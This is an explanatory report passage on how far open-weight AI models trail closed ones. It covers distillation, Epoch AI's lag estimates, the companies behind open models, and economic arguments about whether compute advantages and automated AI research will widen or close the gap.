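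Outsiders who can reach the teacher model only through an API usually train the student on its text. They send the teacher many problems, collect the worked answers, discard the wrong ones and fine-tune the student on the rest. DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning that R1 had helped to generate, to train smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024. When DeepSeek instead trained a Qwen model of the same size by reinforcing the model's own successful attempts, the model scored only 47%.

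Academics have used the same method on a tiny budget. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 problems with reasoning generated by Google's Gemini. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $15. The model's score on AIME 2024, a test of only 30 questions, rose from 8 correct answers (26.7%) to 17 (56.7%), partly because the team also made it reason for longer. But Alibaba had used more than 100,000 times as much compute to pre-train the Qwen model as the fine-tuning took, and Google had paid to develop Gemini.

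Adaptation and distillation both depend on an earlier developer's spending. Developers can train a model from scratch without relying on that spending, but most now use other models' outputs in the later stages. OLMo 3's post-training data, for example, included reasoning and answers from Qwen models. Larger companies also use smaller companies' models. Nvidia trained its Nemotron models partly on DeepSeek's outputs, according to *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026).

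Commercial developers often forbid customers to train competing models on their outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing so through fraudulent accounts. Outsiders cannot tell how much worse these companies' models would be without such data. A developer that relies on distillation, or training on another model's outputs, may also find it hard to surpass that model, although its own model can improve further by training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

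### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI measures the distance between open and closed models with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Few models have taken all the same tests, so a simple average would be misleading. The index instead assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch AI finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. If C equals D, the expected score is 50%. If C is eight points higher than D and a = 0.1, the expected score is 69%.

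The lag of open models behind closed ones is the time since a closed model first reached the level of the best open model. Epoch AI estimated the lag at three months, or about 7 points, in October 2025. From January to May 2026, it averaged four months, or 8 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) compares this gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

There is no single newer figure, because later comparisons cover particular skills or use other rankings. Epoch AI lists several of its own comparisons in *Open-weight models*. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports one by Britain's AI safety institute. The news report on Hugging Face's survey gives the most recent comparison.

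| What the comparison covers | Published | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's general index | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber skills, British institute | August 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, Epoch AI | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Cyber skills, Epoch AI | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| A combined ranking in Hugging Face's survey | December 2026 | 2–5 months |

Hugging Face's business depends on open models, so it has an interest in reporting a short lag, though its range includes Epoch AI's figure of four months. The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private questions. Developers may tune their models to questions they can see, or the questions may leak into the training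 data. All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test, so they exclude any stronger model that a company has kept for its own researchers.

Some open models have come close to the leading models with much less training compute. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and that Grok 4, released five months earlier, took 5 × 10^26, or about 120 times as much. Epoch AI grades the Grok figure as "speculative", so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The two models have almost the same score on the index, 146.5 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 147.4 for Grok 4. When DeepSeek-V3.2 came out, the leading model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, at 153.5.

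Training Apertus took more compute than training DeepSeek-V3.2, so a large public machine can supply enough for a model of DeepSeek-V3.2's class. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP would take about a month on 4,096 H100s and more than 130 years on eight A100s. The Swiss project probably lacked both experience with the later stages of training and the many experiments behind DeepSeek's methods.

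### Who builds the best open models

The leading open-weight models of 2026 come almost entirely from companies, and some of those companies are very large:

- Alibaba, one of China's largest cloud providers, makes Qwen.
- Z.ai makes GLM-5.3, which led the open models in Epoch AI's cyber tests.
- Moonshot, whose investors include Alibaba, makes the Kimi models. It recently released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the largest open-weight model by number of parameters, according to People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026).
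- Nvidia makes Nemotron 3 Ultra, which in June was the strongest American open model.

Z.ai is small compared with OpenAI, but each year it spends more than ten times as much on computing for research and development as the median R1 university in most states spends on all its computing research. It grew out of Tsinghua University, and Epoch AI credits both organisations with an earlier model, GLM-4.6. The success of such companies shows that firms other than the five hyperscalers and their partners can reach the frontier, but it is little evidence that organisations without investors can.

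A model with free weights can still be expensive to run. Wallstreetcn's *刚刚OpenRouter发布2026最值得关注的“开源F4”，开源追上闭源了，差距只剩3到6个月*, a Chinese article on a guide to open models, gives the sizes of DeepSeek's V4 family. The Flash version has 284 billion parameters, which at one byte each would just fit on four chips with 80 gigabytes of memory apiece, the number a typical academic can use. The largest version has 1.6 trillion parameters and would need at least 20 such chips just to store them. DeepSeek charged only 28 cents per million tokens of output from Flash, so many groups would find it cheaper to rent the model than to run it themselves.

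### Research results from rented models

Researchers without any AI chips have used commercial models to solve hard problems. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, worked with ChatGPT for about 12 hours over three days to prove that Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a standard optimisation technique from 1983, always settles on a single solution. Mathematicians had been unable to prove this for four decades.

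In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a larger result, a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, which are the cheapest sets of links that connect every point in a network. Since the 1990s, computer scientists had been able to find one in time proportional to the number of links, but only with an algorithm that makes random choices. The new algorithm is as fast without making random choices. In a blog post that month, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra. The researchers verified, simplified and explained the proof.

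These cases show that a researcher can make a major discovery with a capable model without being able to build one. Mathematics suits this especially well because other people can check a proof without access to the model that found it. A machine-learning group that rents the same model can get ideas for experiments, but it still needs chips to run them. No one can learn from the algorithm how to train a model like Astra, either.

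Researchers who rent can also use only the models that owners choose to offer. In October 2026 Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams published faster algorithms for two other famous problems, based on a proof from an internal Anthropic model. A researcher without an arrangement with the company could not have used that model at any price. Renters can also lose access. Wallstreetcn reported in June 2026 that new American export rules had forced Anthropic to cut off many overseas users from its strongest models, and that some businesses were turning to GLM-5.2 instead. A foreign laboratory that had downloaded an open-weight model could have continued its work, though with a model a few months behind the strongest ones.

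## Economic arguments on whether the gap will last

Companies with growing budgets build most open-weight models, so the short lag of these models is poor evidence of what a university on a fixed budget can expect. Several economists and AI researchers have built simple models of how the gap could develop. They reach different conclusions mostly because they make different assumptions, some of which can be tested against existing measurements.

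### High fixed costs and user feedback

An AI model is expensive to develop and cheap to supply to one more user. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, argue that this favours developers with many customers. If development costs F a year, serving one user costs v, and there are n users, then

average cost per user = F / n + v

Suppose the fixed cost F is $1 billion and the variable cost v is $20 per user. A company with 100 million users has an average cost of $30 per user, while one with 5 million users has an average cost of $220. The larger company can set a price at which the smaller one loses money.

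Rising development costs also reduce the number of companies that can survive. If customers pay $30 billion a year more than it costs to serve them, and a competitive development programme costs $10 billion, the market can support three companies. If the cost of a programme triples while that $30 billion only doubles, the market can support two. Korinek and Vipra consider it unclear which will rise faster. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of a leading training run grew 2.4 times a year. AI companies' revenue has grown about threefold a year, according to figures collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Revenue has therefore roughly kept up so far, although investors still fund much of developers' spending.

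Competition has also been stronger than the cost argument alone would imply. When Korinek and Vipra circulated their first draft in September 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 had a clear lead. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that beat the original GPT-4 in a popular ranking based on users' votes. The top model had only a 55% chance of beating the second in a direct comparison. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding, which suggests that the main barrier to entry was money, a barrier that universities still face.

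Low prices may not last. Like AI companies now, digital platforms went through years of fierce competition and heavy losses in the 2000s, before most failed and the survivors began to earn monopoly profits. Korinek and Vipra see some of the same forces in AI, including customers' reluctance to switch. But ChatGPT users gain little when others join, whereas a social network is useless without other members.

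Data from users is a partial exception, since a popular product produces more training examples. Korinek and Vipra cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that this feedback can favour the follower if the benefit of extra data falls quickly enough. Suppose the leader has 100 million examples, the follower has 10 million, and each collects 10 million more. If the error that more data can remove is proportional to the amount of data to the power −0.3, it falls by 3% for the leader and 19% for the follower. To match the follower's percentage improvement, the leader would have to collect new examples ten times as fast, which a company with ten times as many users might well do.

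The link between users and revenue is easier to see. A company with more users can earn more to spend on computing, whereas a university's computing budget does not grow when more people use its research. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI cites reports that the company would double its quarterly spending on computing in the second quarter, from about $3 billion to $6 billion.

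### Partnerships between cloud companies and developers

A company that controls its chips, cloud service and models can avoid paying other firms' profit margins and can decide which competitors get scarce equipment. The three largest cloud companies have come close to this by investing in AI developers. Microsoft put $13.75 billion into OpenAI, while Amazon put $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion into Anthropic. The US Federal Trade Commission's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) describes the terms, based on internal documents that staff obtained from all five companies.

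To varying degrees, the cloud companies received shares in the developers, part of their revenue, and rights to be consulted or to exclude competitors. The developers got discounted computing and had to spend much of the investment on their partner's cloud. If a developer had to spend $6 billion of an $8 billion investment on the investor's cloud, the investor would get much of its money back as sales. The partners also planned to design chips together, and the cloud companies could see technical and financial information that might help them build competing models.

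The FTC staff raised concerns that other developers might find it harder to get computing power and engineers, that the partners might find it costly to switch cloud companies, and that the cloud companies might exploit what they learned. The report is good evidence about the contracts, but the staff did not measure effects on prices or on competitors' access. They stressed that the report was not a formal economic analysis and made no finding of illegal conduct.

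Later events have weakened the concern about switching providers, at least for the largest developers. Korinek and Vipra had warned that Microsoft, then OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, could use that position to "strangle" OpenAI. OpenAI signed with Google in 2025 and with Amazon in February 2026, and Anthropic has added several suppliers. Small developers have much less bargaining power, and most alternative suppliers are also very large companies.

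### Diminishing returns

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that a developer with a small fixed budget will eventually come close to the leaders. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next. Their formula for a model trained with C FLOP is

loss = 1,070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7

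A language model's loss has an avoidable part and a constant part of 1.7, which no amount of computing removes because text is never fully predictable. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the avoidable part by about 30%, so each cut is smaller in absolute terms than the one before.

In their example, two developers each start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. Every year, for both developers, better algorithms make each FLOP 2.8 times as effective, and better chips provide 1.4 times as many FLOP per dollar. One developer also multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, so its effective compute grows 14-fold a year, compared with about fourfold for the other. The table applies the formula to both.

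| Year | Leader's budget | Avoidable loss, $1,000 budget | Avoidable loss, leader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 6 | $2.1 million | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

The difference peaks after 3.3 years and then shrinks, even though the leader is spending 336,000 times as much by year 10. The timing of the peak depends little on how fast spending grows. If spending grows by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate Cottier and colleagues measured, the peak comes after 3.6 years. The timing depends more on the exponent, and an older estimate of 0.057 delays the peak to about a decade.

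Gundlach and colleagues found mixed evidence for their prediction. On a test of general knowledge, models that cost $0.50–1 per million tokens quickly caught up with the best models at any price. Good models had therefore become cheap to use, but rich companies had built many of them. When the team compared open models by size, as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap seemed to stay the same or grow. They called the data inconclusive.

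### More access and a continuing lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more organisations can reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect is that every organisation gets a better model for the same money.

Suppose training a model with some useful ability costs $100 million, and better chips and algorithms then make training ten times as efficient.

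| Organisation | Budget | What the budget buys after the gain, at the old cost |
|---|---|---|
| Large firm | $100 million | $1 billion of training |
| Smaller company | $10 million | $100 million of training |
| University group | $1 million | $10 million of training |

After the first tenfold gain, the smaller company can train the model that only the large firm could train before. The university group needs a second tenfold gain to do the same. The large firm can now train a model that nobody could afford earlier, so it is still the first to discover new abilities. Its budget also still buys 100 times as much training as the university's.

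The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

The two arguments are close under the formula from *Meek Models*. With a hundredth of the large firm's compute, the university has about twice the firm's avoidable loss both before and after the gain, although the absolute difference shrinks by 30%. If the large firm also raises its budget, the ratio grows, reaching about seven in the ten-year example above.

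Pilz and colleagues expect smaller organisations to catch up where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further improvement hardly matters. In financial trading, by contrast, a firm with a slightly better model can take most of the profit. Large firms may also keep their best algorithms secret or use custom chips that outsiders get later or at a higher price.

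### How the choice of measure changes the answer

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson returned to the question with Fogelson and Brown in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). The paper proves that the gap always closes on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test score, if both developers' effective compute keeps growing exponentially. On a measure without a limit, the gap closes only if performance rises very slowly with compute C (more slowly than log log C, under some mild conditions).

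Better algorithms can narrow the gap on one measure and widen it on another. Suppose that on tasks made up of independent steps, a small developer's model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and a large developer's on 0.1%. The models then complete about 90% and 99% of ten-step tasks, and the longest tasks they complete half the time have 69 and 693 steps. If better algorithms cut both error rates tenfold, the gap on ten-step tasks shrinks from about nine percentage points to one, while the gap in the length of the longest task grows from about 620 steps to 6,200.

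Both results come from the same error rates, so the right measure depends on what people need the model for. A cheap phone can already beat the world chess champion, so someone who only wants to beat human players gains nothing from a bigger chess computer. A company that wants an AI system to manage a month-long project may pay a lot for fewer mistakes. Fogelson and colleagues therefore expect power to concentrate in some fields and spread in others. They also warn that the gap can widen for a long time before it closes, even on a measure with a limit.

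### Algorithms that help large developers more

*Meek Models* assumes that better algorithms help small and large developers equally. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes how they could instead favor developers with the most compute. If capability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, a new algorithm can lift the whole line, which helps every developer equally, or make it steeper, which helps those with the most compute more than others.

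*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that the largest gains had steepened the line relating performance to compute. An earlier study had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. The team removed well-known improvements from small models, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain at that scale, and the total was still less than a hundredfold after adding estimates from other papers.

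The researchers then trained transformers and an older type of network, the LSTM, at several sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly modest loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a lower loss. Extending these trends to 2023 budgets gave a total gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and data contributed 3.7. These two changes account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms, which are used because the gains multiply.

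The direction of this result is more convincing than its size. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, less than 1/200 as many as the 7-billion-parameter model used as an example throughout. The team acknowledge that more careful tuning might improve the LSTM at large scale. They ran no experiments on training data, and the study stops in 2023, before reasoning models.

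The team estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold for runs of 10^16 FLOP, but eight A100s at 40% utilisation do that much work in ten seconds. In a month they do 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP, a fifth of the study's 2023 budget. A university group with eight A100s has therefore probably had most of the benefit of the transformer. It may still miss later methods that help only in much larger runs, and it would struggle to discover them because they look unimpressive in small experiments.

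Cunningham and colleagues summarise the group's estimates as 1.5-fold progress a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. With these rates in the *Meek Models* example, the difference in loss peaks at 0.36 instead of 0.20, after 4.4 years instead of 3.3. At year 10 it is 0.25, nearly three times as large as in the original example. The difference still shrinks eventually, as Fogelson and colleagues say it must, but a lead that lasts ten years could decide which companies survive.

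### AI systems that do research

A company with many chips can now use some of them to run AI agents that write code and carry out experiments. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a simple way to count this labour:

effective AI researchers = K × C^γ

Here K is the compute that runs the agents, C is their capability, and γ is how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more agents. A company with a thousand times as much compute can run a thousand times as many agents. If it also keeps its best model for internal use, each agent does better work.

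Korinek and Vipra argue that the leader could pull steadily ahead if further progress does not become harder too quickly, because a better model helps to build the next one sooner.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score behind the main estimate of the open-weight lag. They calculate that for progress to keep accelerating, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a figure of about 9%. At that rate, a gain of one point eventually leads to about 0.6 of a further point, then 0.35, and the effect dies out.

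A leader can still benefit from a loop this weak. If each company used only its own models for research, the combined gains would eventually turn a one-point lead from some other source into a lead of about 2.4 points. The real effect is probably smaller, because followers can rent or download strong models.

The 9% figure is a rough estimate based on engineers' own reports, and it seems to be rising. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This growth and the company's heavy spending on agents suggest that it already uses a good deal of compute to perform research labour.

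There are several reasons why automated research might progress more slowly than this loop suggests:

- **Experiments.** If half of a project's time goes on writing code and half on waiting for experiments, agents that write code ten times as fast make the project only 1.8 times as fast.
- **Data.** Agents may improve quickly at tasks that a computer can check, such as making code faster, but lack the data to improve at medicine or management.
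- **Institutions.** Governments could restrict the use of AI in research or, as Korinek and Vipra suggest, require leading companies to share results and give outsiders quick access to their best tools.

A shortage of compute for experiments would slow the leading companies, but it could still widen the gap, because universities have even less. A shortage of data might do more to narrow it, especially if hospitals and other public bodies hold data the companies lack.

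The leaders' growth also has a limit. Once OpenAI and Anthropic have few other chip users left to displace, they could keep quadrupling their compute only if global spending on AI equipment more than doubled every year. Epoch AI thinks that would require AI to greatly accelerate economic growth.

### What would settle the disagreement

Pilz and colleagues and *Meek Models* both predict that large developers will reach new capabilities first and smaller ones will follow, but they disagree about how much the remaining lead is worth. Prices could help answer that question. If customers keep paying much more for the newest model than for one that is a year old, the lead is valuable, whatever the test scores show. If they stop, the leaders will find it hard to pay for further growth in compute.

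Experiments could test whether small developers get the full benefit of new algorithms. A public laboratory could train a model every year on the same budget, using only published methods, and compare it with the leading models on test scores and the length of tasks it can complete. It could also try each new method at several scales. Steady progress at a fixed budget would support *Meek Models*. If most of the gains appeared only in the largest runs, small developers would have to wait much longer to catch up.

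The argument about automated research depends on information that companies hold. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how much they spend on researchers, experiments and agents. Ideally, companies would randomly vary how much labour and compute each team gets. An easier option is to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. If extra researchers helped little without extra compute, experiments would be the main limit on progress.

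If automated research is widening the gap, followers should take longer and longer to match the leaders. Epoch AI's general index showed little sign of this up to May 2026, but such a lead would appear first in the models that companies keep for their own researchers.
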